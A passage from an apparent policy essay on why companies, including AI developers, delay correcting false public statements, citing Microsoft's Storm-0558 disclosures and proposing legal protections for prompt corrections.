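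The same worry applies to corrections. Suppose a company discovers that something it published is false. Correcting it will cost *c* in criticism, lawsuits and fines. Leaving it alone will cost a larger amount, *F*, but only if someone exposes the error, which has a probability *e*. A company that cares only about its own costs will correct the statement when

c < e × F

If exposure of an error would cost a company $50 million and has a 10% chance of happening, the company will correct the error only if doing so costs less than $5 million. These numbers are invented, but the pattern fits Microsoft's record. Microsoft quickly admitted that its SharePoint fix was faulty, when exposure was almost certain, but was slow to correct its crash dump post, when exposure was very unlikely.

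AI developers' errors will usually be hard for outsiders to see, because the developers hold most of the evidence. The objection is therefore partly right, since a heavy penalty for correcting a statement would do the most damage where outsiders can't find the error themselves. The penalty should grow with the time a company waits after learning the truth, so that a correction in the first week draws only a small one. Governments can also raise *e* by giving independent investigators access to the evidence, as OpenAI did voluntarily with METR and Redwood.

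The board's criticism of Microsoft is consistent with this, since it faulted the company for taking so long to make the correction. The police in Philadelphia also did not object to Anthropic's decision to come forward. Companies may not notice the difference between criticism of a disclosure and criticism of something else when the headlines are bad, but legislators can write that difference into the rules.

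Moran's incident reporting bill is meant to make candor less risky by barring anyone from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it, except to enforce the reporting law itself. Governments could act on the information to prevent a danger to national security or public safety, but they could not otherwise use it to regulate the developer. These protections would probably encourage fuller reports. But the bill would also keep reports secret from the public, and a regulator who learned from one that a developer guarded its weights badly might have trouble using it to justify stricter rules.

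A narrower protection would serve the public better. US federal courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove that the owner was negligent, partly because owners might otherwise leave the danger in place. Congress could extend this rule to prompt corrections. If a company corrected a statement within, say, 14 days of learning it was wrong, nobody could use the correction to prove that the original was dishonest. The company would still be liable if other evidence, such as internal messages, showed that it had lied.

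If fear of criticism led companies to publish less, some of what they left out would be no loss. Microsoft's customers would have been better informed if its September 2023 post had omitted the crash dump explanation and said only that the company did not know how Storm-0558 got the key.
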